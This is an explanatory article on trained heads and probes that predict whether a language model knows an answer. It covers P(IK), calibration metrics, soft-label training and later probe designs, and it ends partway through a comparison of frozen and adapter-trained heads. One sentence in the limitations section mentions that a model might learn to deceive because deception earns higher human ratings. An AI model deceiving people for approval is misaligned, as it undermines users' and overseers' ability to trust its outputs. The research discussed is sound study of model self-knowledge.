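# Trained heads that predict whether a language model knows an answer

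## What does it mean to predict that a model knows an answer?

A self-knowledge head is a small trained predictor attached to a language model. It uses numbers that the model computes internally while processing a question to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known example and calls the estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know". An accurate head would be useful mainly because it takes little computation. Software could use the estimate to decline a question, fetch a document or call a stronger model before generating any of the answer.

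In this research, "know" has a narrow meaning that can be measured by counting. This meaning only makes sense given how a language model produces text.

### From question to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model generates an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text it uses to compute the next. Pretraining fits the model's parameters to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, including instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

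A language model passes text through a few dozen layers to predict the next token. Each token position has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attention block brings in information from earlier positions and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Because attention can use information from all earlier positions, the hidden state at the last token of a question can draw on the whole question. The original P(IK) head makes its prediction from the hidden state at that token.

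To pick the next token, the model turns its final hidden state into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, high temperatures spread it out, and at $T=0$ the software always picks the most likely token (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*).

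One question in Kadavath and colleagues' prompts is "Who was the third president of the United States?" If a model could give only three answers, each a single token, with logits of 2 for Jefferson, 1 for Adams and 0 for Monroe, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, they would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With the same parameters, the model would answer correctly about two times in three at a temperature of 1 and nearly nine times in ten at 0.5.

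### Probes and value heads

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

A linear head that reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 trained parameters, compared with seven billion in the model itself. The model has to process the question anyway, so the prediction adds almost no computation.

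A value head is an extra output built into the model that gives a single number instead of a distribution over next tokens. It can be mathematically identical to a linear probe, but the model may be trained along with the head, as it was for P(IK), and this training can change the hidden states to improve the prediction. A probe is trained on a frozen model, so it can only use information already in the hidden states.

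*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method. A successful probe shows that hidden states carry information that predicts the model's success, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the information is about the model at all. The hidden states may only encode that the question is about an obscure rodeo. A useful comparison is therefore an assessor, which predicts the model's success using only the question's text or a numerical summary of it made by other software.

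Self-knowledge heads also differ in when they read the model. A question-only head, such as P(IK), reads it after the question and before any answer, so it gives one prediction per question. An answer-aware head reads it during or after the answer, so its prediction can depend on what the model wrote.

### Expected accuracy as a definition of knowing

Suppose the model answers the presidents question 30 times at a temperature of 1, and 20 of the answers are Jefferson. The share that is correct, 0.67, estimates the model's expected accuracy on that question. Kadavath and colleagues call this share the ground-truth P(IK). Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define the underlying quantity as the share in the limit of infinitely many samples:

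$$\mu(x) = \Pr[\text{an answer sampled from the model for question } x \text{ is correct}]$$

In this literature, a model "knows" an answer when $\mu$ is high. Knowing is a matter of degree, and a P(IK) of 0.70 is a prediction that about seven in ten sampled answers will be right.

Thirty samples give a rather imprecise estimate of $\mu$. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/k}$ for $k$ samples. With 20 correct out of 30, the standard error is 0.086, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues draw 100 answers per question, which reduces the 95% margin of error to at most about ±0.10.

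Expected accuracy also depends on the rest of the set-up, including the prompt and the grader. For example, a strict string comparison may reject a correct answer in unusual wording. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) accounts for context by pairing each question with different subsets of the available evidence and counting the correct answers separately for each pairing. Each question then has many expected accuracies, and a good predictor has to predict how they change with the evidence.

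Expected accuracy also depends on temperature. In the three-token example, lowering the temperature raises $\mu$ from 0.67 towards 1, but if Adams had the highest logit, it would push $\mu$ towards 0. On real question sets these changes mostly cancel out. Yang and colleagues found that the average expected accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, was 0.488 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.496 at 0.15. Expected accuracy on single questions typically changed by about 0.10, though some of that was sampling noise. Wu and colleagues stress that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures, citing a competition mathematics problem that one model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This could matter to someone who draws a thousand answers and keeps the best, but it is a difference of only 0.002 in expected accuracy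 and may well be luck.

A footnote in the 2022 paper gives a more basic objection, which it credits to the researcher Owain Evans. A model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 might not know what "composite" means and simply pick an integer in that range at random. It would be right 74% of the time, because 25 of the 100 integers are prime and the number 1 is neither prime nor composite. Its P(IK) should therefore be about 0.74, even though nobody would say that it knows the answer.

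Philosophers have long wanted to exclude lucky guesses from knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) maps five philosophical accounts of knowledge onto language models and describes two ways to do this. Crispin Sartwell's account defines knowledge as true belief, and a guess is not a belief. The account it takes from Robert Nozick requires justification, which a guess lacks. Expected accuracy counts every right answer, including lucky guesses, without requiring belief or justification.

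How much this matters depends on how the prediction is used. For the composite-integer question, 0.74 is exactly right as a forecast, and it is all a system needs to decide whether to get a second opinion, but it is badly wrong as a claim about self-knowledge. The problem is also worse for some question formats. Random guessing scores 0.25 on a four-option test and 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, but almost 0 on a question like "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", so the problem is fairly small for open-ended trivia. On a mixture of formats, a head could score well partly by recognising the format.

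The definition can also fail in the other direction. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose that a model knows a fact to the extent that some scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, then trained a linear probe to score question-answer pairs. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries, which makes expected accuracy on those questions practically zero. Whether the model "really" knows these answers depends on how far one trusts the probe, since it was itself trained on labelled answers. Either way, a P(IK) head that outputs a value near 0 on such a question has made the right forecast.

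### Four different numbers for one question

Papers on this topic use several probabilities that are easy to confuse. All of them can be computed for the presidents question, and their values can differ. The values below are invented.

P(IK) is the output of the head after the question and before any answer, say 0.70. It concerns this particular model's future answers.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when a new prompt shows it a question, such as who the third US president was, with a proposed answer, such as "James Monroe", and asks whether that answer is true or false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of the two words, $z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}$. If only those two words are possible, the probability is $\sigma(z)$, so a difference of 2.4 in favour of "True" gives 0.92. P(True) depends on the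 proposed answer, so for the same question the model might give Jefferson 0.92 and Monroe 0.20. Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) addresses a question about the world. Models can differ in whether they will name Jefferson, but that doesn't change whether he was the third president.

Yang and colleagues later used "P(True)" for a different prompt, which shows the model only the question and asks whether it can answer, yes or no. This version is an alternative to P(IK), and its figures are not comparable with the 2022 P(True) figures.

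Token probability is what the model assigns to the tokens of an answer as it generates them. For an answer of several tokens one multiplies:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

If "Thomas" has probability 0.42 and "Jefferson" after it has 0.95, then "Thomas Jefferson" gets 0.40. That is well below the expected accuracy of 0.67, but the gap doesn't have to reflect uncertainty about the president, because the rest of the probability may be on "Jefferson" alone or on "It was Thomas Jefferson." At a temperature of 1, expected accuracy is the sum of $P(a \mid q)$ over every string the grader would accept, so it can be much higher than the probability of any single string. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities because each additional token multiplies in another number below 1, so Gekhman and colleagues also test a length-normalised version, the geometric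 mean of the token probabilities.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked, such as "90%". Because it is text, it is available even when the hidden states and logits are not. The model can be asked for it before or after answering, which changes what it predicts.

### Ranking and calibration

A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the questions to which a head gives 0.70, 70 per cent should be answered correctly. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins and average the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its observed share of successes. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Other papers use bins of equal width, which can give different results.

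AUROC measures only how well the scores rank successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. It is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. Predicting 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 on right-or-wrong outcomes.

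Here are two made-up heads on six questions, three of which the model answers correctly.

| Question | Answer | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.425 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.288 | 0.250 |

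Head A ranks the answers perfectly, giving every right answer a higher score than every wrong one, but its probabilities are far too low. With two bins of three questions each, the upper bin has an average prediction of 0.25 and a success rate of 1, a gap of 0.75. The lower bin has an average prediction of 0.10 and a success rate of 0, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is the mean of these gaps, 0.425. Head B gives every question a score of 0.50, so all the questions fall in one bin. That score matches the overall success rate, which makes the ECE zero. Head B also has a better Brier score than Head A, although its scores don't distinguish any question from another.

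Head A is still the better choice because its scores are in the right order. Even a crude rule, such as reporting 0.95 for scores above 0.175 and 0.05 for the rest, would cut its Brier score to 0.0025. No such rule can fix Head B. Real recalibration methods are smoother. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, on 500 labelled question-answer pairs and replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. However, recalibration needs labelled examples that resemble the questions the head will later score.

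*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a real case similar to Head B. It tested two models' answer probabilities on medical exam questions and corrected them by dividing the logits by a single fitted temperature. For one of the models, Jais, this left a small ECE but an AUROC of only 0.579 to 0.600, because the corrected confidence was close to the average success rate on nearly every question. A low ECE alone is therefore little evidence that a predictor is useful.

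### One answer or many

The table above scores each prediction against a single right or wrong answer, but P(IK) forecasts the rate of correct answers. Yang and colleagues distinguish response calibration, which compares a score with the correctness of one sampled answer, from capability calibration, which compares it with expected accuracy. The two targets can differ widely. When the researchers sampled one TriviaQA answer per question from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the questions with a wrong answer had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1.

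Write $s$ for the score, $\mu$ for expected accuracy, and $C$ for the correctness of one sampled answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The error on one question is $(s-C)^2$ by the first standard and $(s-\mu)^2$ by the second. Yang and colleagues prove that the two Brier scores, once the first is averaged over the answers the model might give, differ by exactly the variance of correctness. For a single question:

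$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-C)^2\big] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

To prove this, we expand the left side to get $s^2 - 2s\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[C^2]$. Since $C$ is either 0 or 1, $C^2$ equals $C$, so both expectations equal $\mu$. This gives $s^2 - 2s\mu + \mu$, which is the right side multiplied out.

In the running example, 20 of 30 answers are correct and the head outputs 0.70. If we treat 20/30 as the exact expected accuracy, the head's squared error against it is only $(0.70-0.6667)^2 = 0.0011$. The variance of a single answer's correctness is $0.6667 \times 0.3333 = 0.2222$, so the expected squared error against a single answer is $0.0011 + 0.2222 = 0.2233$. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the squared error is 0.09 for the two-thirds of answers that are right and 0.49 for the third that are wrong. A nearly perfect forecast therefore scores only slightly better than always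 outputting 0.5, which scores 0.25. Almost all of the forecast's error comes from the randomness of sampling, which no question-only head could remove.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the two standards have different ideal scores, 0 or 1 for a single response and $\mu$ for capability. This is true of a score that can depend on the answer. The identity above treats $s$ as fixed before the answer is drawn, as it is for every question-only head. The variance term then does not contain $s$, so $s=\mu$ minimises both sides. If two question-only heads are compared on the same questions, the choice of standard changes the size of the numbers and the amount of noise but not, on average, which head does better. The choice matters a great deal when comparing a question-only head with an answer-aware one, because the answer-aware head's score can depend on which answer was drawn.

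The choice also matters when we use the probability in a further calculation. The chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, which is 0.988 for four tries at the presidents question. Someone who had only the record of one answer would forecast 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Scoring against an estimate of $\mu$ reintroduces a little of the noise. With $k$ samples, the expected squared error grows by $\mu(1-\mu)/k$. In the example, this is 0.0074 for 30 samples, more than six times the head's own error. Yang and colleagues give a correction and note that it doesn't change the ranking of methods, because it subtracts the same amount from each one's error.

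Kadavath and colleagues use a third scoring method for their P(IK) results. They turn the share of correct answers into a yes-or-no label, usually based on whether it exceeds one half, and compute AUROC and Brier scores against that label. The presidents question then counts as known, so the head's prediction of 0.70 has a squared error of 0.09. Predicting the true rate of 0.67 would give a slightly worse error of 0.11, and predicting 1 would give 0. The prediction of 0.70 scores 0.0011, 0.2233 and 0.09 under the three methods, so Brier scores from different papers cannot be compared without checking what each one was measured against.

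## How was the first P(IK) head trained, and how well did it do?

Kadavath and colleagues describe an earlier chatbot experiment as perhaps the work most similar to their own on P(IK). In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues wanted the chatbot BlenderBot to sound confident only when it was likely to be right. The 2.7-billion-parameter model answered just 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but worded 29% of its answers confidently.

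The researchers trained a small network, called a calibrator, on BlenderBot's hidden states for 50,000 questions and its answers. The calibrator estimated the probability that an answer was right, and a fine-tuned version of the chatbot then reworded the answer to sound confident or doubtful. The calibrator had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018. Always predicting 4.8%, roughly the share of answers that were right, would also give an ECE close to zero, so the low score is little evidence that the calibrator could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

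Log loss is more informative here. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. Always predicting 4.8% would score about 0.193. The calibrator scored 0.165, and a version that read only the question scored 0.180. BERT, a separate language model that saw only the text, scored 0.164, so BlenderBot's hidden states gave no visible advantage over the text alone. Rewording the chatbot's answers raised the share of confident answers that were right from 13.7% to 38.9%, but it reduced the number of confident answers from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793.

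In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to predict, after every token of a solution, whether that solution was correct. Like Mielke and colleagues' main calibrator, this was an answer-aware head, and they used it to pick the best of 100 finished solutions.

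The P(IK) head makes its prediction before the model answers. Mielke and colleagues had tried this only as a side experiment, with one answer per question. Kadavath and colleagues made it their main task. They sampled many answers to each question, trained the head on the fraction that were correct, and compared models of four sizes.

### Turning trivia answers into labels

The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were pretrained on 850 billion tokens and had no post-training. Kadavath and colleagues chose TriviaQA for the first heads because it has a large training set. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it from 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts.

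A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets, so it might follow a bare question with more questions. Each prompt therefore began with ten other randomly chosen TriviaQA questions and their answers. One of them asks where the intercostal muscles are and gives the answer "between the ribs". The new question came last, followed by "Answer:". The examples were meant to make the model reply in the right format, because the grader compared strings.

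For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and graded them. They then made 30 copies of the question, one for each answer, and labelled each copy "I know" if that answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers therefore appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head's input did not include the answers.

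These labels record whether an answer passed the string comparison, which is not quite the same as whether it was true. Mielke and colleagues compared a similar check with human judgements of BlenderBot's replies. People accepted 85% of the replies that passed the check, and 91% of the replies that people accepted had passed it. BlenderBot wrote full sentences, so the check may work better on short trivia answers, but a head trained on such labels will still learn some of the grader's mistakes.

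Researchers still use this labelling step. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) follows the 2022 method with 20 answers per question, which gives 21 possible levels from 0/20 to 20/20. It calls the measured share of correct answers P(IK), whereas in the original work P(IK) usually means the head's prediction of that share.

### Why the copies amount to a soft label

The head was trained with cross-entropy, which is the log loss described above. If the head outputs $p$, a copy labelled "I know" costs $-\ln p$ and a copy labelled "I don't know" costs $-\ln(1-p)$. All 30 copies have the same input, so they all get the same $p$. For 20 copies of one kind and 10 of the other, the total is

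$$L(p) = -20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p) = 30\left[-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy for a single copy with a label of 2/3, known as a soft label because it lies between 0 and 1. The two losses differ only by a factor of 30. This factor is the same for every question, so it doesn't change which parameters are best. To find the minimum, we set the derivative to zero:

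$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{20}{p} + \frac{10}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 20(1-p) = 10p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The second derivative, $20/p^2 + 10/(1-p)^2$, is always positive, so this is the only minimum. The same steps with $m$ right answers out of $k$ give $p = m/k$.

The minimum loss per copy is 0.637. The loss is 0.639 for a prediction of 0.70, 0.693 for 0.50 and 1.033 for 0.95, so a small error barely raises it and overconfidence raises it a lot. Even a perfect head can't bring the loss to zero on this question, because no single prediction can match both kinds of label.

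The loss is also linear in the label, so averaging it over all the answers the model might have given replaces the observed share 2/3 with the expected accuracy $\mu$ and moves the minimum to $p=\mu$. This holds even with one sampled answer per question. Drawing 30 answers makes the labels less noisy without changing what the head learns to predict.

Cross-entropy also helps with calibration. Suppose the head computes $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $30(p - 2/3)$, which is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the observed share. When training has fully converged, the derivative with respect to the constant is zero, so these gaps add up to zero over the training questions and the average prediction equals the average success rate. A trained head's average prediction should therefore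 be about right on questions like those it was trained on, though its predictions near 0.2 or 0.9 may still be inaccurate.

### Training the head and the whole model

The value head produces a number at every token position. Kadavath and colleagues computed the training loss only at the last token of the input, and they read the score there at test time. The input ends with "Answer:", so this is where the model would begin to answer. One can read the score earlier, such as halfway through a question, but the head was not trained on partial questions.

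The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was a third of the rate used in pretraining. Each update used a batch of 7,680 copies, the number produced by 256 questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that a larger batch than usual was important because the labels were noisy. The soft-label equivalence holds exactly at every update if all the copies of a question are in the same batch, but only on average if they are shuffled across batches. In a shuffled set, a question may be labelled "I know" in one update and "I don't know" in the next. A large batch averages out much of this noise. If the copies are independent, the noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so it would be about 5.5 times smaller with 7,680 copies than with 256.

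Training updated all of the language model's parameters as well as the head's. Many later papers cite P(IK) but train only a small classifier on a frozen model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say they replaced the fine-tuning with logistic regression on the final hidden state because it is much simpler and depends less on the random seed. Their scores for this method therefore don't measure how well the original P(IK) head performs.

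Fine-tuning the whole model also limits what the results can show. During training, the model could learn to compute new features, including features of the question that it never used for answering. The P(IK) results show that a pretrained model is a good starting point for learning to predict whether it knows an answer, but not that it already represented this before fine-tuning.

The labels describe the original model's answers, but the head is attached to a changed copy, and training on P(IK) alone does nothing to preserve that copy's ability to answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained heads on ten open models together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. With the adapters on, the models could no longer answer questions. Adapters can be switched off, but after full fine-tuning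 someone would probably have to keep two 52-billion-parameter models, one to predict and one to answer. Processing the question with the second model still takes far less compute than sampling 30 answers, but much more than a linear probe on the answering model, which would add almost none.

### The alternative of asking for a percentage

Kadavath and colleagues also considered training the model to state its confidence. The prompt asks "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and the model writes a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They had hoped that the model could then adapt to a new kind of question from a few examples in the prompt, which a newly added value head can't do without training. They saw no major gains in early experiments and chose the value head, but thought the idea was worth returning to.

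Kadavath and colleagues chose to focus their effort on the head, and they published no scores comparing it with training the model to generate the number. Yax and colleagues cite this 2022 work as having shown that a head gives better results, which is a stronger claim than Kadavath and colleagues reported. Yax and colleagues' own figures don't settle the matter either. The correlation with accuracy was 0.73 for trained heads and only 0.04 for stated confidence, but the models stating their confidence had not been trained to do so. As they note, the comparison changes both the format and the training.

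Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained a model to state its confidence, with mixed results. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a percentage after its answer to an arithmetic question. The label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so even $10 \times 10 = 100$ could get a low label, because GPT-3 was often wrong on two-digit multiplication. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, which was better than the 0.341 for a constant prediction. On multiplication and division, the model's 0.155 was no better than the constant's 0.153. Stated confidence can therefore carry some information after training. But GPT-3 gave these percentages after answering, and only on arithmetic, so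 we can't tell whether they would have matched a value head on trivia questions it hadn't yet answered.

### Results on held-out trivia

On TriviaQA questions kept out of training, the 52-billion-parameter model's head had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. For both scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers to it are right. The AUROC means that, given one known and one unknown question, the head gives the known one a higher score about 86% of the time.

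If the head predicted the share of right answers perfectly, its AUROC would be 1, because every known question has a higher share than every unknown one. The shortfall of 0.136 therefore comes from errors in the ranking. Some of these errors may be fairly harmless, such as ranking a question with 15 right answers out of 30, which counts as unknown, above one with 16, which counts as known.

The Brier score is harder to interpret. Against yes-or-no labels, even a perfect prediction of the share would not score zero. The score also depends on how many questions the model knows. The best constant prediction scores 0.25 if the model knows half the questions and 0.21 if it knows 70%. For a model that knows as little trivia as BlenderBot, always predicting 4.8% would score 0.046. A score of 0.151 is therefore clearly better than a constant prediction if the model knows half the questions, but it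 would be much worse than one for BlenderBot.

Kadavath and colleagues plotted predicted against observed frequencies for all four model sizes and found that the larger models were very well calibrated, while the smallest had higher calibration error. This is encouraging, but the training loss pushes towards calibration on exactly this kind of question. The benefit of size is less obvious for ranking. In a separate experiment, two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data had AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.872 on TriviaQA and Brier scores of 0.149 and 0.144, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because each head was predicting a different model's answers, but it suggests that most of the gain from size on familiar trivia comes below 12 billion parameters. Adding arithmetic, story completion and Python problems to the training data made little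 difference on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.873 and a Brier score of 0.145 for the largest model.

The held-out questions may also overlap with the training questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 questions from TriviaQA's usual test set by hand and found that 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In one pair, the first question asks on which North Sea island both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and the second asks where Aidan founded a monastery, adding that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name.

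If the head saw one of these questions in training, it could do well on the other by memorizing whether the model had answered the first correctly. A 52-billion-parameter model with every parameter trainable has plenty of capacity for this. It is unclear how much this affected the P(IK) results, because Kadavath and colleagues may have split the questions differently and the model doesn't always answer a paraphrase correctly at the same rate. A useful check would be to score the head only on questions with no paraphrase in the training set. Until someone does that, 0.864 is best taken as a result for questions very similar to the training set.

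### Limits that the researchers named

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that the head might be learning how hard a question is in general, and they used the two 12-billion-parameter models to try to test this. They reported that calibration was often poor on tasks outside the training data, and said their evidence on generalisation was limited in power and scope because it came from only five datasets of sampled answers. They also tried simpler signals, such as the entropy of the sampled answers, which can partly separate known from unknown questions without training a head.

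Some of the limits the researchers listed concern what counts as a correct answer. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, and the experiments don't distinguish the truth from what people say. If the answer key contains a common misconception, a model that repeats it is marked correct, and a good P(IK) head will predict that. The researchers were also interested in future systems that might know things people don't, which a trivia set with human-written answers can't test. They also didn't address the possibility that a model might learn to deceive, for example because deception earned it higher ratings from people.

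Kadavath and colleagues trained all the P(IK) heads on models without post-training, whereas almost every model that people now use has had it. They warned that some of their methods might work less well after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. They briefly tested one such model and found that its probabilities for answer options were badly calibrated until they raised the temperature to 2.5, but they did not train a P(IK) head on it.

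## How are later heads built, and which choices matter?

Most later self-knowledge heads take much less computation to build than the first P(IK) head, because the language model stays frozen. Researchers run it over thousands of questions, save a hidden state for each one, grade the answers and train a small classifier to predict the grades. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built question-only heads this way for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 160 hours of GPU time, mostly to collect the hidden states. Training a head took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

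The labels usually differ too. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took one answer at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) and labelled it right or wrong. Most of the later studies also use one greedy answer per question. A model that decodes greedily always gives the same answer, so its expected accuracy on a question is either 0 or 1. The example model gets the presidents question right two times in three at a temperature of 1, but its greedy answer would be labelled right because Jefferson is the most likely answer. Heads trained on these labels predict whether the greedy answer is right, which is not quite the same as P(IK), and the predictions may be wrong for someone who samples at a higher temperature.

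### A direction from two averages

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about the simplest classifier possible. They averaged the hidden states of the questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtracted. With $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the two averages, the difference-of-means direction is

$$w = m_+ - m_-$$

The score of a new hidden state $h$ is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint $m$ between the averages:

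$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - m)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of $(4, 3)$ for right answers and $(1, -1)$ for wrong ones. Then $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A question with hidden state $(3.5, 3)$ scores $(1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4)/5 = 2.2$. The score is positive, so the question lies on the side of the right answers.

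The 2.2 is a distance, not a probability. The logistic function would turn it into 0.90, but that would not be the chance that the model is right. Doubling every hidden state would raise the score to 4.4 and the logistic value to 0.99 without making the model any more likely to be right. The score also doesn't account for how often the model is right overall, because each average is taken within its own group. Models with 90% and 10% accuracy could have the same two averages, and a score of zero would then correspond to very different chances of being right.

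One can turn a score $s$ into a probability by fitting $\sigma(\alpha s + \beta)$ on some labelled questions, as with the recalibration of P(True) described earlier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues skipped this step and relied mainly on AUROC, but one of their results shows why the step matters. They trained a direction for Ministral 8B on trivia and tested it on questions about which country a city is in. The direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy was only 0.500 because the cut-off, also chosen on trivia, was in the wrong place. A direction and cut-off both fitted to city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774.

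### Logistic regression and small networks

Logistic regression is the linear probe defined earlier, trained with cross-entropy, so it outputs a probability directly. It can also account for correlations between dimensions, which the difference of means ignores. Its main weakness is overfitting. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some set of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random.

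Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, faced this problem with a probe that had about 355 training examples and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. Di Cicco first used principal component analysis to compress the hidden states into fewer numbers that kept 95% of their variance, then added a penalty on large weights. Cross-validation most often selected the strongest of the five penalties tested.

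A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of simple units between the hidden state and the output:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(w_2^\top \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

An MLP head can learn patterns that no single direction can capture, such as success being likely at middle values of some quantity but unlikely at both extremes. It also needs many more parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, an MLP with 256 units has about 1.05 million, compared with 4,097 for a linear head.

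A linear head is a sensible default for short answers, since the extra capacity of non-linear heads has brought little benefit so far. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares a linear probe with a 256-unit MLP on hidden states from before the answer, and reports little or no gain from the MLP under ordinary decoding. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also tried non-linear heads on five open models and kept the linear ones because they performed best most consistently. The exception in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* is GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, which reasons at length before answering. There, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64 when predicting whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. Even for this model, the MLP lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the target was the model's success rate.

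### Frozen features or trained ones

The original P(IK) training changed the whole model, but a head can also be trained as a probe while the model stays frozen. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared using frozen features with a form of training that takes little compute. It tested LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and a post-trained version of each. The heads were answer-aware, meaning that each took a question and the model's greedy answer as input and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

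They built three versions. "Probe" was a small neural network on the last-layer hidden state of the frozen model. "LoRA" used the same network but added trainable adapters to the model, so that training could change the hidden states. "LoRA + Prompt" used the adapters without a separate network. They prompted the model to judge whether the answer was correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and trained the adapters so that the model gave each option the right probability.

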